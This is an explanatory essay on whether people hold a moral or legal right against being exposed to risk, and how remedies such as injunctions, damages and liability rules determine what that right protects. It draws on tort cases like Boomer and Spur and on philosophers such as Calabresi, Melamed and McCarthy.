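# Is there a right to be free from risk, and does the remedy decide what it protects?

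## Rights, risks and remedies: the basic ideas

Almost everything people do exposes somebody else to some risk of harm. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether the people exposed have a right against this, and whether such a right would let them refuse the risk or only claim money.

Suppose a company wants to build a chemical plant beside a town. The plant would make something useful at a profit, but it would also give each of its thousand nearest neighbours a 1-in-100,000 chance of death every year. The company cannot remove all of the danger, and nobody knows which neighbour, if any, will die. May the plant run? Who pays for the danger itself, or for a death if one occurs?

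### Permission and payment

Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, separates two decisions for the state. The first is which risks to let some citizens impose on others, which depends on whether we would want to prevent the act altogether if we could. The second arises once someone has acted, with or without permission, and somebody has been hurt. The state must then decide whether the victim should receive compensation, and whether it should come from the person who acted or from the state. Because these decisions are separate, a company that has to pay compensation has not necessarily done something it should not have done. The same two questions arise in tort law, the branch of private law under which one person can sue another for wrongs such as careless injury. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*,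 tort law addresses how people may treat each other and whose problem it is when things go wrong.

The answers can combine in several ways. Negligence law links them, since a driver who fails to take reasonable care and injures someone has done what the law forbids and must also pay for the injury. But a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has committed a crime and has no victim to compensate. The plant might hold a licence and still owe damages for every death, or it might owe nothing, leaving the loss with the dead neighbour's family. New Zealand has replaced negligence suits over personal injury with a general public insurance scheme, so an injured person's compensation there does not depend on successfully suing whoever caused the injury.

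Moral philosophers find the same variety outside the law. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) starts from the observation that we may impose some risks on a person only with her consent and others without it, and that at least sometimes we must compensate her if harm follows. In his dissertation, *Morality and Risk*, he goes further, arguing that many impositions of risk are permissible but that whoever imposes the risk then owes something for the risk itself. One important way to meet that obligation, he argues, is to guarantee compensation if the harm occurs. Endörfer, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, sees compensation as a likely compromise where an activity is too beneficial for an outright ban to be defensible.

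In practice, the two questions are still connected. A company that expects to pay compensation for deaths may fit better valves or decide not to build. Fried concedes that the rule about payment changes the incentive to act in the first place. A rule that seems to affect only who pays can therefore also determine how much danger the neighbours live with.

### Risk, expected loss and pure risk

The word "risk" has several technical meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five in wide use, among them the unwanted event itself, its cause, and its probability. For the question of rights it is best to keep two quantities in view, the probability of a harm and its severity, and to call any act that exposes another person to a chance of harm a risk imposition. The two quantities combine by multiplication. If a court would value a death at $10 million, each neighbour's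 expected loss from the plant is

1/100,000 × $10,000,000 = $100 a year.

Many risk analysts call this product, the expectation value, "the risk". That usage entered their field with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an assessment of accidents at nuclear power stations. Some analysts regard it as the only correct usage.

The product is convenient, but it omits both how the deaths are grouped and how likely it is that anyone dies. Across the thousand neighbours, the plant causes an expected 0.01 deaths a year, or one in a century. That figure is the same whether the plant leaks a little poison that kills neighbours singly and at random, or has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an explosion that kills all thousand at once. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, discusses a polluter who exposes each of a million people downstream to a one-in-a-million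 chance of harm. The expected number of victims is exactly one, but if the individual risks are independent, the chance of at least one victim is about 63 percent (Smith gives it as approximately 64).

The plant's 1-in-100,000 figure is an estimate. Engineers can work out how often a familiar kind of valve fails from long records, but for a new kind they have to rely on expert judgement. Strictly speaking, only textbook dice and coins have probabilities that anyone knows for certain. The figure also applies to the plant as designed, with a given set of precautions. Fried treats driving at 50 miles an hour and driving at 65 as two different acts. In the same way, a plant with a second containment wall is a different proposal from a plant without one, so the question is always whether the plant may run at a certain level of safety.

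Most of the time, the danger causes no harm. An exposure to a chance of harm that never results in harm is called a pure risk. In the standard example, a man spins the cylinder of a revolver with one bullet in it, aims at the head of someone who is asleep, and pulls the trigger on an empty chamber. The sleeper suffers no injury or fear, and never finds out. Smith holds that the act still has the usual marks of an offence against the sleeper's rights: a bystander could have used force to stop it, the state could punish it, and the gunman's amusement, however great, could not justify it. In an ordinary year every neighbour of the plant also bears a pure risk, though without the malice. Some philosophers count even a pure risk as a kind of harm, because it sets back a person's welfare or narrows her options. Others distinguish risk from harm, but Fried objects that they are the same conduct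 seen before and after the event. The important point for the law is that nobody can identify the pure risks in advance, and a rule that applies only after an injury will never cover them.

### Claims and infringements

The right that the neighbours might have against the plant's danger is a claim right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* takes its definition from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld: one person has a claim that another do something if and only if the other has a duty *to that person* to do it. An employee has a claim to her wages, for example, because her employer owes them to her. Some claims run against everyone and need no contract, such as a child's claim not to suffer abuse. If the neighbours have a claim against exposure, then the company owes each neighbour a separate duty not to expose her. That goes further than saying that the danger is regrettable,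 or even that the company ought not to create it.

Because the duty is owed to a particular person, she can usually release the other party from it. A householder who invites a guest in waives her claim that the guest stay off her land. A neighbour of the plant might likewise agree to accept the danger, for a price or out of loyalty to the company, but her agreement would release the company only from its duty to her.

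A right can be moral or legal. Moral reasons support a moral right regardless of the law, while a legal right comes from the laws of a particular society. Much of the disagreement over risk depends on which kind of right people have in mind.

An act can be permissible even when someone has a right against it. Suppose someone falls suddenly ill and can survive only by taking a dose from a stranger's large stock of medicine, with no time to ask. The stranger has a right that others leave the medicine alone, yet most people would think the sick person may take it. Philosophers call taking it an infringement of the stranger's right, meaning an act against the right, whether or not it is justified. Some keep "violation" for unjustified infringements.

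We therefore can't infer a person's rights from whether an act is permissible. An act may be permissible because no one has a right against it, or even though someone does. Stockholm University's research project description, *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, explains that this difference matters because the rights to self-defence and compensation both depend on an earlier right that someone has infringed or is about to infringe. The neighbours have nothing to complain of if the plant may run because they have no claim against it, but the company may well owe them something if the plant may run despite their claims.

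### Remedies, and three ways to protect an entitlement

A remedy is what a court or another authority will order when someone infringes a right or threatens to. In tort cases it is usually damages, a sum that the wrongdoer pays to the injured party. In a limited range of cases it is an injunction, an order to stop an activity or not to begin it. The wrongdoer normally owes damages only once harm has occurred, so this is called harm-based liability. The law could instead make people pay for exposing others to risk, whether or not harm follows. Under this risk-based liability, the company would owe every neighbour something every year.

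The standard vocabulary for comparing remedies comes from *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, by the American lawyers Calabresi and Melamed (1972). They start from conflicts of interest, such as when one person wants to make noise and another wants silence. Unless the law decides whose interest prevails, the stronger party will get its way. They call the law's decision an entitlement. The law must also decide how to protect the entitlement, and they distinguish three kinds of protection, all of which can apply to a single house.

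Under a property rule, others can take an entitlement only if the holder consents and accepts the price, as when an ordinary buyer acquires her house. Under a liability rule, they can take it without her consent if they pay a price that someone else sets. The government does this when it buys her house compulsorily to make room for a road, and she cannot hold out for more because she is fond of the house. An inalienability rule forbids the transfer even if the holder agrees to it. For example, courts will not uphold the sale of her house if she was drunk when she signed. Some sales, such as that of a kidney, are forbidden whatever the seller's state of mind.

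A property rule would give each of the plant's thousand neighbours a veto. A liability rule would let the plant run so long as the company paid compensation set by a court. An inalienability rule would keep it shut even if the whole town wanted it open. Calabresi and Melamed saw that the choice of rule matters a great deal for accidents. If everyone held a property entitlement not to suffer accidental injury, a driver would have to find all the people he might hit and buy from each, beforehand, the right to injure them. The bargaining would often cost so much that worthwhile activities would never take place.

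### Permitted risk and trigger

People who argue over dangerous activities often speak of a "threshold for intervention", which can mean either the permitted risk or the trigger. The permitted risk is the highest risk at which an activity still goes ahead under a given remedy. If the plant would run at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 100,000 for each neighbour but not at 1 in 10,000, the permitted risk lies somewhere between the two. The trigger is what a claimant must show before the remedy is available, such as that someone has died or faces exposure, and how firmly the claimant must prove it.

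Each remedy has different requirements. Fried explains that a claimant seeking an injunction against a risk must show that she is likely to suffer serious harm and that damages afterwards would not be an adequate remedy. She must also learn of the danger early enough to go to court. Few people manage all of this. To get damages, she must normally show actual harm, a requirement Fried attributes to the remedy sought, not to the scope of the right. A regulator can act without proof of likely or actual harm. It can keep a drug off the market until the maker has shown that it meets the required standards, or fine a factory for breaking a safety rule even if nobody was hurt.

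A tort claimant must prove that her case is more probable than not, a lighter burden than the criminal law's "beyond a reasonable doubt". This probability is separate from the probability of harm. A neighbour might prove conclusively that the plant exposes her to a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, but the chance would still be 1 in 100,000. The evidence that a chemical is dangerous at all may be weak even though the danger, if real, is severe. Scientists rightly require strong proof before they accept that an effect exists, but an airline with an inconclusive sign of a serious engine defect should still delay the flight. For the same reason, lawmakers can set the level of evidence that triggers a legal rule well below scientific proof.

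A change of remedy can lower the permitted risk while making the trigger harder to meet. Suppose the town replaces damages for deaths with injunctions that any neighbour may seek. In theory the permitted risk falls, because a company that would have run the plant and paid for the occasional death now needs every neighbour's agreement. But a widow suing for damages can point to a death, whereas the neighbours must persuade a court of a harm that has not happened. If the court requires serious harm to be *likely*, a chance of 1 in 100,000 is too small, so the neighbours lose and the plant runs. The limit that a remedy sets on risk applies only where somebody can actually obtain the remedy.

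Now suppose the town instead charges the company for exposing its neighbours to the risk. The charge applies even if nobody dies or falls ill. At $100 for each neighbour, it comes to $100,000 a year, and a plant that makes a million dollars in profit will pay and keep operating. The neighbours can easily use this remedy, but it doesn't end their exposure.

The permitted risk and the trigger can vary separately because the first depends on what a remedy requires of the company, and the second on what it requires of the person seeking it. Courts have a reason to demand stronger proof for stricter remedies, since an injunction granted in error closes a harmless plant, while a mistaken award of damages mostly transfers money between the parties. People who call for a "lower threshold" may therefore want less permitted risk or less required proof, and a reform that achieves one may give up some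 of the other.

### Four positions

There are four competing accounts of the neighbours' position. The first, which grows out of Calabresi and Melamed's work, treats freedom from risk as an entitlement whose content depends on the rule that protects it. McCarthy and Michael Zimmerman defend the second, that every person has a moral right that others not impose risks of harm on her, whatever remedy the law attaches, and that this right is stronger when the harm is more probable or more severe. The third is libertarian. Its supporters, following Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), think of rights as boundaries that others may not cross without consent, and ask when compensation can replace that consent. The fourth, which is standard in modern regulation, is that the state should permit a risky activity when its expected benefits to society exceed its expected costs, and should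 decide separately who bears the losses.

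## The view that freedom from risk is an entitlement defined by its protection

Calabresi and Melamed argue that the law must decide together whose interest prevails in the dispute over the chemical plant and how to protect the winner. They insist that a state can't avoid the first decision by doing nothing. When a court leaves the cost of a car accident with the injured pedestrian, the state has in effect given the driver an entitlement to be free of liability. The state will also defend that entitlement, since the police will stop the pedestrian's friends if they try to take the money from the driver by force. By the same reasoning, a town with no law about chemical plants has already decided in favour of the plant.

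A society may favour one side because that is efficient or because of who would end up richer. The two lawyers also allow for "other justice reasons", though they admit they find it hard to say what these are.

### The four rules

Calabresi and Melamed's main example is a polluter, Taney, with a single neighbour, Marshall. Lawyers already recognised three ways for a court to settle a dispute between them. It could forbid the pollution unless Marshall agreed to it, let Taney pollute and pay for the damage, or find that Taney had done nothing unlawful and leave Marshall to pay him to stop. Either a property rule or a liability rule could protect Marshall's entitlement, but only a property rule seemed available to protect Taney's. They therefore added a fourth rule, under which Marshall may stop the pollution but must compensate Taney. All four rules can also be applied to a risk.

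| Rule | Pollution | The risk from the chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Injunction (the neighbour's entitlement, property rule) | Taney may pollute only if Marshall agrees, at a price Marshall accepts | The plant may run only if every neighbour agrees to the danger |
| 2. Damages (the neighbour's entitlement, liability rule) | Taney may pollute but must pay a sum that a court sets | The plant may run, but the company must pay, either for deaths or for the exposure itself |
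| 3. No remedy (the polluter's entitlement, property rule) | Taney may pollute, and Marshall must meet his price to stop him | The plant may run, and neighbours who want it safer must buy the improvement from the company |
| 4. Compensated shutdown (the polluter's entitlement, liability rule) | Marshall may stop Taney but must cover his losses | The neighbours may close the plant but must cover the company's losses |

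The best-known example of the damages rule comes from a cement works near Albany, New York. According to Judge Bergan's opinion in *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (1970), neighbouring landowners sued over dirt, smoke and vibration. The trial court found a nuisance, which is an unlawful interference with the use of someone's land, and awarded temporary damages, but it refused to stop the plant. New York courts had traditionally answered a substantial nuisance with an unconditional injunction, but the company had invested about $45 million in this plant, which employed more than 300 people. The state's highest court ordered an injunction that would lapse as soon as the company paid permanent damages, so the landowners won their case but could not stop the plant from operating once they were paid. PastPaperHero's *Boomer v. Atl. Cement Co*, a study aid for law students, puts those damages at roughly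 $185,000 for all the plaintiffs together.

The usual example of a compensated shutdown is *Spur Industries v. Del E. Webb Development Co.*, which the Arizona Supreme Court decided in 1972. Del Webb had built a retirement community near an existing cattle feedlot, and the smell and flies drove buyers away. The court ordered the feedlot to close or move, and ordered Del Webb to pay for it. Coleman and Kraus (1986), in *Rethinking the Theory of Legal Rights*, treat the decision as a straightforward use of the fourth rule. Fennell (2007), in *Property and Half-Torts*, doubts that it was. Under that rule the developer could have chosen either to pay and stop the nuisance or to keep its money and put up with it. But the court closed the feedlot on grounds of public health and made Del Webb pay, so neither side had a choice. The difference is considerable when the harm is a risk. Neighbours with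 an option to close the plant could decide that their safety was not worth the price, whereas neighbours under an order like the one in *Spur* would have to pay for the closure anyway.

### Reasons for choosing a rule

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, a court that gave an entitlement to the wrong party could do little economic harm, because whoever valued it more would keep it or buy it. Calabresi and Melamed accept this with a qualification. What people will pay depends on how rich they are, and an entitlement is itself a form of wealth. A society that entitles people to silence may therefore end up with a different amount of noise from one that entitles them to make noise, even if bargaining costs nothing.

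In practice bargaining is difficult, especially when it involves many people. Suppose each of a town's 100,000 citizens would pay $100 for a park on land that belongs to 1,000 owners, and each owner values his plot at $8,000. The park is worth $10 million to the citizens, and the land is worth only $8 million to its owners. The park may still never open, because every owner has a reason to hold out for a bigger share of the $2 million surplus. Citizens can also prevent the deal by pretending not to care about the park in the hope that others will pay. If each of the plant's thousand neighbours could obtain an injunction, each could hold out as the landowners do. Without any remedy, they would face the same problem as the citizens, since each would like the others to pay for a second containment wall.

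The right rule therefore depends on how much the court knows. If it is confident that the polluter can avoid the damage more cheaply than the neighbours can, it should grant an injunction, and if it is confident of the opposite, it should refuse any remedy. When it cannot tell, and there are too many people to bargain, Calabresi and Melamed would use a liability rule, which makes the polluter pay damages. If a factory cannot pay for the harm it does and stay in business, its activity was not worth its costs.

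A compensated shutdown can apply the same test from the other side, and it may suit a society that also cares who ends up poorer. Suppose a factory burns cheap coal, dirties a rich suburb, and employs low-paid workers. The workers might lose their jobs if a court issued an injunction or awarded large damages. If the homeowners can make the factory burn better coal but must pay the difference, the air improves and the people who can afford it pay for it. Courts are badly placed to divide the bill among thousands of homeowners, so a legislature usually has to make this rule.

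However, a liability rule works well only if courts value the harm accurately. Krauss (1998), in *Property Rules v. Liability Rules*, gives the example of a polluter who is doing $120,000 worth of harm and could stop for $100,000. The judge overlooks what the affected property means to its owner and sets damages at $90,000. The polluter pays and keeps polluting, although stopping would have cost less than the harm. Krauss concludes that if courts find it as hard to value harm as the parties find it to bargain, the economic case for choosing between damages and injunctions seems to disappear. The error could be large for a risk of death, since courts cannot ask someone who has died what payment she would have accepted.

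A court can set a price on a risk, but Calabresi and Melamed argue that it should not let a thief keep a watch by paying what it is worth. They reason that the thief could have made the owner an offer, and that his readiness to pay the market price does not show that he values the watch more than its owner does. The criminal law therefore adds a penalty to the value of the goods, to stop people from turning property rules into liability rules whenever it suits them. A driver can't make such an offer, because he doesn't know whom he will injure until it is too late to bargain. As Krauss observes, people impose small risks on each other even by pushing a trolley round a supermarket, and no court will forbid that in advance.

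### Entitlements that nobody may sell

Calabresi and Melamed give several reasons why the law might forbid a sale between willing parties, one of which is harm to other people. If Taney sells his land to a polluter, his neighbours suffer, and there may be too many of them to combine and buy him off. The state could tax the sale by the amount of the harm, but if no buyer would ever pay so high a tax, a ban achieves the same result without the expense of calculating it. Some harms also cannot be given a monetary value, such as the distress people feel at seeing others sell themselves into slavery.

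The remaining reasons concern the seller. People sometimes bind themselves in advance against temptation, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast, and the law can do the same for them. It can also act on the paternalistic view that they don't know what is good for them.

One argument for banning the sale of an entitlement is that the present generation may be able to tolerate pollution that leaves later generations with damage they cannot reverse. This argument matters even more for long-lasting risks. The plant's neighbours could accept payment for their own danger, but hardly on behalf of whoever lives in their houses fifty years from now. Calabresi and Melamed are still wary of such arguments, because a ban on selling also makes some people richer and others poorer. If a town may not sell its entitlement to clean water, its beaches might stay beautiful for wealthy visitors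 while its own citizens lose their jobs at the factory.

### Separating the risk from the harm

Fennell argues that "the entitlement to pollute" combines two things, because every tort of this kind consists of a risky act and a harmful result, which she calls "half-torts". Scholars of accident law have long distinguished the act from the result, but those who used the four rules to discuss property mostly have not.

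Suppose Andrew and Betty share a community garden, and Andrew has permission to spray herbicide that may kill Betty's vegetables. His permission is a privilege, meaning that the law will not stop him from spraying, but it gives him no right that the vegetables die. If Betty covers them with a tarpaulin, or rain washes the herbicide away, Andrew has no grounds for complaint. Similarly, a factory with permission to emit smoke has no right that the smoke reach anyone's lungs.

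If a court closes the factory and nobody bargains to reopen it, somebody is certain to bear the cost of closing, and the state will impose that cost by force if necessary. If the court allows the risky activity instead, the people nearby have some chance of escaping harm, through luck or their own precautions.

Fennell therefore asks whether the law permits the risky activity and who bears the costs of permitting or prohibiting it, rather than who holds the entitlement. The law can set separate rules for each activity, however narrowly it defines them. For example, it might permit both attentive driving and driving while talking on the phone, but make only drivers on the phone pay for injuries they cause.

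Under her distinction, the chemical plant's neighbours might have a claim against the exposure, a claim to be paid for injuries, or both. If the company holds a licence but owes damages for every death, it may impose the risk but is not entitled to cause the deaths. The distinction also explains why the damages rule in the table has two versions for a risk. Smoke and the dirty washing it causes arrive almost together, so there is little reason to price the exposure and the harm separately. But when the risk is a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, most of the exposure never leads to any harm, so paying for the exposure is very different from paying for the harm.

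### How the entitlement changes the price of safety

Some safety standards require a precaution only if it costs less than the injuries it is expected to prevent. Geistfeld (2014), in *The Tort Entitlement to Physical Security as the Distributive Basis*, argues that a regulator cannot apply such a standard without first deciding who is entitled to what, because the cost of an injury depends on who holds the entitlement. If the people at risk have no entitlement to safety, the cost is the most they would pay to be rid of the danger, whereas if they have one, it is the least they would accept for putting up with it. If the danger is certain death, a person can pay no more than everything she has, but there may be no sum she would accept.

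He illustrates the point with a driver and a pedestrian. They are strangers, so neither can pay the other before they meet on the road, and an accident would kill the pedestrian, so she could not collect damages afterwards. If she is entitled to actual compensation for the danger, stating a price helps her only if it leads the regulator to reduce the risk, so she names an infinite one. Every precaution, including giving up driving, is worth taking to avoid an infinite cost.

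Now suppose the driver holds the entitlement. The pedestrian ought to pay him for the trouble of driving carefully, but he cannot collect from her either. He names an infinite price for his trouble, so under the same standard he need not take any care.

Richard Posner, an American judge and a leading economic theorist of law, has argued that the two measures are roughly equal for the small risks of ordinary life, and studies of the labour market support him. Geistfeld agrees that his own two results are extreme, because they depend on letting people demand money they will never receive. Lawmakers could instead tell the pedestrian to name the price she would accept if the payment were real. Geistfeld replies that this instruction already limits what she is entitled to, and that no cost-benefit analysis can supply the instruction. That seems right, but it supports a more modest conclusion than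 his example suggests. If payment is realistic and the risk is small, the choice of entitlement may change the required level of safety only a little.

This argument also raises a problem for choosing entitlements by efficiency alone. If costs depend on entitlements, more than one assignment can be efficient, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

Geistfeld himself reads American tort law as giving people a compensatory entitlement to physical security. Security has priority over other people's liberty, but not absolute priority, so they may do dangerous things if the potential victims are adequately compensated. The compensation need not be money. Two drivers who pass on the road endanger each other about equally, and each benefits from being free to drive, so each would prefer a rule that requires reasonable care to one that makes drivers pay for every injury. The chemical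 plant's neighbours pose no such danger to the company, so they have a stronger claim to damages. Some conduct, such as rape, shows such contempt for the victim's autonomy that an obligation to pay would not be enough, and the law must forbid and punish it.

### What the right contains

The strongest case for the view is that "a right against risk" means very little until we know who may lift it and at what price. Two towns could have charters declaring that every resident has a right to be free from dangerous exposure. In one town, any resident can keep the chemical plant closed. In the other, the plant may open without residents' consent if it pays each of them $100 a year. The wording is identical, but only residents of the first town can refuse the danger. A resident of either town would therefore learn more about her right from these rules than from the charter.

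Coleman and Kraus find it odd that a rule like the second town's could protect someone's right to a thing while letting other people take it without her consent. On what they call the classical liberal theory, to have a right is to control something. A liability rule transfers that control to anyone willing to pay. It may still deter some people from taking the thing, and it preserves the value of what they take, but a certain level of welfare is not the same as control. A classical liberal would conclude that the idea of a right protected by a liability rule makes no sense.

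They avoid the puzzle by denying that liability rules protect rights. On their account, when the law labels an interest a right, it only marks that interest as special. Knowing that Jones has a right to his watch does not tell us when somebody else may have it. They ask what a liability rule would be protecting if the right were already complete without it. They compare the rules to mathematical functions, which take a right as input and produce specific claims as output. A property rule gives Jones a claim that nobody take the watch without his agreement. A liability rule gives him a claim to compensation, so a person who takes the watch and pays in full has respected his right completely.

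This gives the view a firmer basis, but it also rules out a cruder version, on which we could infer a person's right from the order a court makes. Coleman and Kraus describe two people who break into a mountain cabin, a vandal who wrecks it for fun and a hiker who burns the furniture to survive a blizzard. Most people would say that both owe the owner compensation, but that payment could play either of two roles. It may make the taking legitimate, so that the owner has no further complaint. Or the taking may be legitimate only if the owner agrees to it, in which case the payment makes up for a wrong without cancelling it.

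Damages resemble a fee for permission in some cases but not in others. In *Spano v. Perini Corp.* (1969), a construction firm blasted carefully but still damaged a nearby garage, and its payment could plausibly count as the price of permission to blast. That description does not fit the damages a drunk driver pays. The law can also punish him, which would be hard to explain if paying had made his conduct acceptable.

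Coleman and Kraus's account is also limited to rights that institutions create. They concede that a critic could still say that justice requires more and that no right should consist of a claim to money alone.

### A right not to be harmed, or a right to be paid

The same issue divides two recent writers on strict liability, under which a person must pay for the harm she causes even if she took all reasonable care. Keating (2025), in *Reasonableness and Risk*, replies to critics of his 2022 book of the same title. One of them, Papayannis (2025), objects in *Tort Law without Interpersonal Justice* to the book's claim that in many such cases nobody has a duty not to harm, only a duty to repair the harm afterwards. In the book's analysis of *Boomer*, the cement company did nothing wrong by operating once it had taken all possible precautions, but it would have done wrong by refusing to pay.

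Papayannis thinks this gives the neighbours too little. He argues that a good reason to run a risk is not a good reason to cause the harm. In the film *The Deer Hunter*, a prisoner plays Russian roulette because it is his only chance of escape. He has good reason to risk killing himself, but none to kill himself. Likewise, society may have reason to let a cement works operate without having any reason to want its neighbours' land covered in dust. Papayannis also asks why a person's body should get less protection from someone who uses explosives than from someone who rides a bicycle. He adds that if the harm was not a wrong, it is hard to see what the damages are supposed to correct.

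Under Papayannis's alternative, the neighbours have a right that the company not harm them, even when it cannot avoid doing so. He accepts the drawback that people will sometimes have duties they cannot fulfil, and points out that negligence law already works this way. Even the most careful driver will be distracted at some point, but that does not excuse him when it happens.

Keating denies that he has turned strict liability into a price for permission to do harm. He calls the wrong "conditional", and argues that making people pay even when they took every care recognises the moral importance of inflicting harm. It is not clear how far this differs from the view he denies holding, because Coleman and Kraus had already used almost the same expression, "conditionally wrong", for conduct that payment makes legitimate.

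The dispute has little effect on what a court would do. Papayannis says that a duty not to harm does not normally justify an injunction against a lawful activity, so on either account the cement works stays open and pays damages. The dispute does affect what the company should do before anyone goes to court. Suppose it could prevent the dust for slightly more than it expects to pay in damages. It has no reason to spend the extra money if damages are simply a price, but it does if its neighbours have a right not to be harmed, even if no court would make it prevent the dust.

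The best reply for those who think that protection defines the entitlement is to ask not only who may lift the right and at what price, but also whether payment makes the harm lawful or only compensates for it. Calabresi and Melamed had already done something similar with theft, where the extra penalty shows that nobody can buy permission to steal by paying the market price. The reply works, but it makes the view less tidy, because someone has to judge which harms are wrongs, and a list of remedies does not always settle that. For example, the payment ordered in *Boomer* can be read as making the harm lawful or as only compensating for it.

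Neither writer's account of strict liability would compensate the neighbours for risk alone. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron imagined two equally careless drivers, Fate and Fortune, of whom only Fate injures somebody. Papayannis holds that they did quite different things. He allows that Fortune may have wronged the people he endangered, but not in a way that lets them sue. So in a year when the chemical plant kills nobody, its neighbours have no claim for damages. To have one, they would need an entitlement attached to the exposure itself. A legislature could create that entitlement by making the company pay for the risk, although McCarthy would say that the neighbours have a moral right against the exposure whatever the legislature does.

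## The view that there is a moral right against risk, whatever the remedy

According to McCarthy's Risk Thesis, each of us has a right that other people not impose risks of harm on us. If he is correct, the company acts against every neighbour's right whenever it runs the chemical plant, even in a year when nobody dies and even if no law gives the neighbours a claim. That would not settle whether the company acts wrongly.

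McCarthy does not derive this right from a deeper principle. People who agree about which acts are permissible can still disagree about which rights exist, and he thinks they should ask which list of rights best explains the judgements they share. A good list should be simple and help with cases they are unsure about. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, illustrates the judgements to be explained. If a woman has a right that a man not break her nose, then, other things being equal, he ought not to break it, she may defend herself if he tries, and he ought to pay her medical bills if he succeeds. We make similar judgements about people who impose risks, and McCarthy argues that a single right explains those judgements.

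### The Trade-off Idea

The obvious objection, that such a right would forbid driving, cooking and most of ordinary life, depends on rights being absolute. The case of the sick person who takes a stranger's medicine suggests that they are not. Someone who wants to keep rights absolute could say that the stranger has only a right that nobody take the medicine *impermissibly*. McCarthy replies that this right explains nothing, because we would have to know what was permissible before we could apply it. They could instead write an exception for emergencies into the right, but then it is hard to see why the sick person should compensate the stranger afterwards, as most people think he should.

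McCarthy therefore borrows what he calls the Trade-off Idea from Thomson. Roughly, infringing a right is permissible if the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds the right. Nobody may take the stranger's medicine for a little pleasure, and even the sick person may not take it if the stranger needs it to survive. Some burdens may be so heavy that no amount of good could justify them.

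McCarthy measures how much a risk burdens someone by the expected loss, so a smaller risk takes less good to justify. An ordinary car journey needs very little justification. Speeding needs much more, though getting a critically injured passenger to hospital may be enough. In normal circumstances nothing would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without her consent.

### Consent, force and punishment

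Consent can make the radiation permissible, for example if a volunteer agrees to take part in an experiment. McCarthy adds that even when the Trade-off Idea permits an infringement, one should normally ask first, unless asking would be too much trouble. It often is too much trouble when the infringement is a risk. A driver, for example, doesn't know whom he will endanger, and there may be thousands of them. The chemical company could write to its thousand neighbours fairly easily, so it should ask them, but it may go ahead even if some refuse, provided the plant does enough good.

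The right also helps to explain when people may use force. McCarthy suggests that force is permissible only against acts that are both impermissible and infringements of a right, and only in proportion to the danger. This would explain why nobody may use force to stop a neighbour from lighting his gas stove, which is permissible although it slightly endangers the people next door, or to stop a man from being rude, which is impermissible but infringes no right. Playing Russian roulette on a sleeper meets both conditions, provided that the sleeper has a right against the risk. McCarthy says that almost the same account applies to punishment by the state.

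### A right against high risks only

Thomson accepts what she calls the Harm Thesis, that we have claims against others that they not cause us harm. According to McCarthy, she rejects the Risk Thesis, partly because it implies trivial infringements of rights. If a driver passing a pedestrian exposes her to a 1-in-10-million chance of death, it seems odd to say he has infringed her rights.

Smith presses this point with an even smaller risk, the chance of at most one in billions that making toast will start a fire that kills a neighbour. One can accept that saving a life may justify infringing a right and still deny that wanting toast could ever do so. McCarthy thinks the idea that such small risks infringe rights may seem odd because of a lingering belief that rights are absolute. He also suspects that people take small risks to large numbers less seriously than they should, and points out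 that philosophers can accept the Risk Thesis without urging anyone to accuse passing drivers of infringing their rights.

The natural compromise is the High-Risk Thesis, which limits the right to high risks. Thomson suggested it, McCarthy says, but went on to reject it. He rejects it too, and his main example is the case behind Smith's polluter: a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical without paying for safe disposal. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour will face a 1-in-100,000 chance of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people will each face a 1-in-a-million chance. The expected numbers of deaths are

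pond: 1 × 1/100,000 = 0.00001

river: 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1

By this measure the river is a hundred thousand times worse. But if a 1-in-100,000 risk counts as high and a 1-in-a-million risk does not, dumping the chemical in the pond infringes the neighbour's right and pouring it into the river infringes nobody's, so the man should choose the river if rights were all that mattered.

Wherever the cut-off is set, a polluter can stay below it by spreading the danger over more people. With a cut-off at 1 in 100,000, an act that gave each of 300 million people a 1-in-200,000 chance of death would infringe no one's right, even though it would cause 1,500 expected deaths.

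McCarthy judges that if dumping the chemical in the pond is impermissible for a given benefit, so is dumping it in the river for the same benefit. He thinks the most natural explanation is that the rights of the million people add up. But he admits that nobody has a clear theory of how rights add up, so he does not treat the example as decisive. The lack of a theory matters because the Trade-off Idea, as he first states it, compares the good with the burden on a single right-holder. Suppose that a death counts as a $10 million loss and that dumping the chemical saves the man $90. The burden on the neighbour at the pond is $100, so the saving does not justify it. The burden on each person downstream is only $10, so dumping in the river might pass the test if we consider each person separately. It clearly fails only if we add the burdens, which total $10 million. The Risk Thesis, unlike the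 High-Risk Thesis, implies that there are a million infringements, but it does not imply that we should add them.

### The Sunday drive and the revolver

A man drives in the country every Sunday for pleasure, and each drive has a one-in-a-million chance of killing Jones, who lives near the road. This seems permissible. Suppose he would get the same pleasure from a game in which he points a revolver with a million chambers and one bullet at Jones and pulls the trigger. The harm, the probability and the pleasure are the same, so under the Trade-off Idea the game should be permissible if the drive is, yet many people would say that he must not play. Nozick, who discussed the comparison earlier, thought the game differed from activities like driving because it has no value for society.

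McCarthy suggests that anyone who treats the driver and the player differently is probably responding to their intentions. The driver foresees a risk to Jones, while the player intends one, and an intended infringement may be harder to justify. McCarthy counts this as another reason to reject the High-Risk Thesis, because if a one-in-a-million risk is too small to infringe a right, we can't explain the difference within a theory of rights by appealing to an intention to infringe one.

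Smith gives two examples to show that intention cannot be the whole difference. In the first, somebody offers a man with a broken toaster a slice of toast if he will play the low-risk game on his neighbour. He wants the toast and has no wish to endanger her. He still must not play, and a bystander could still use force to stop him. In the second, a man who doesn't like toast runs his toaster only because it slightly endangers his neighbour. His motive is nasty, but it would be disproportionate for her to break his fingers, or even to smash the toaster. These examples are persuasive because changing the intentions hardly affects what other people may do about either act.

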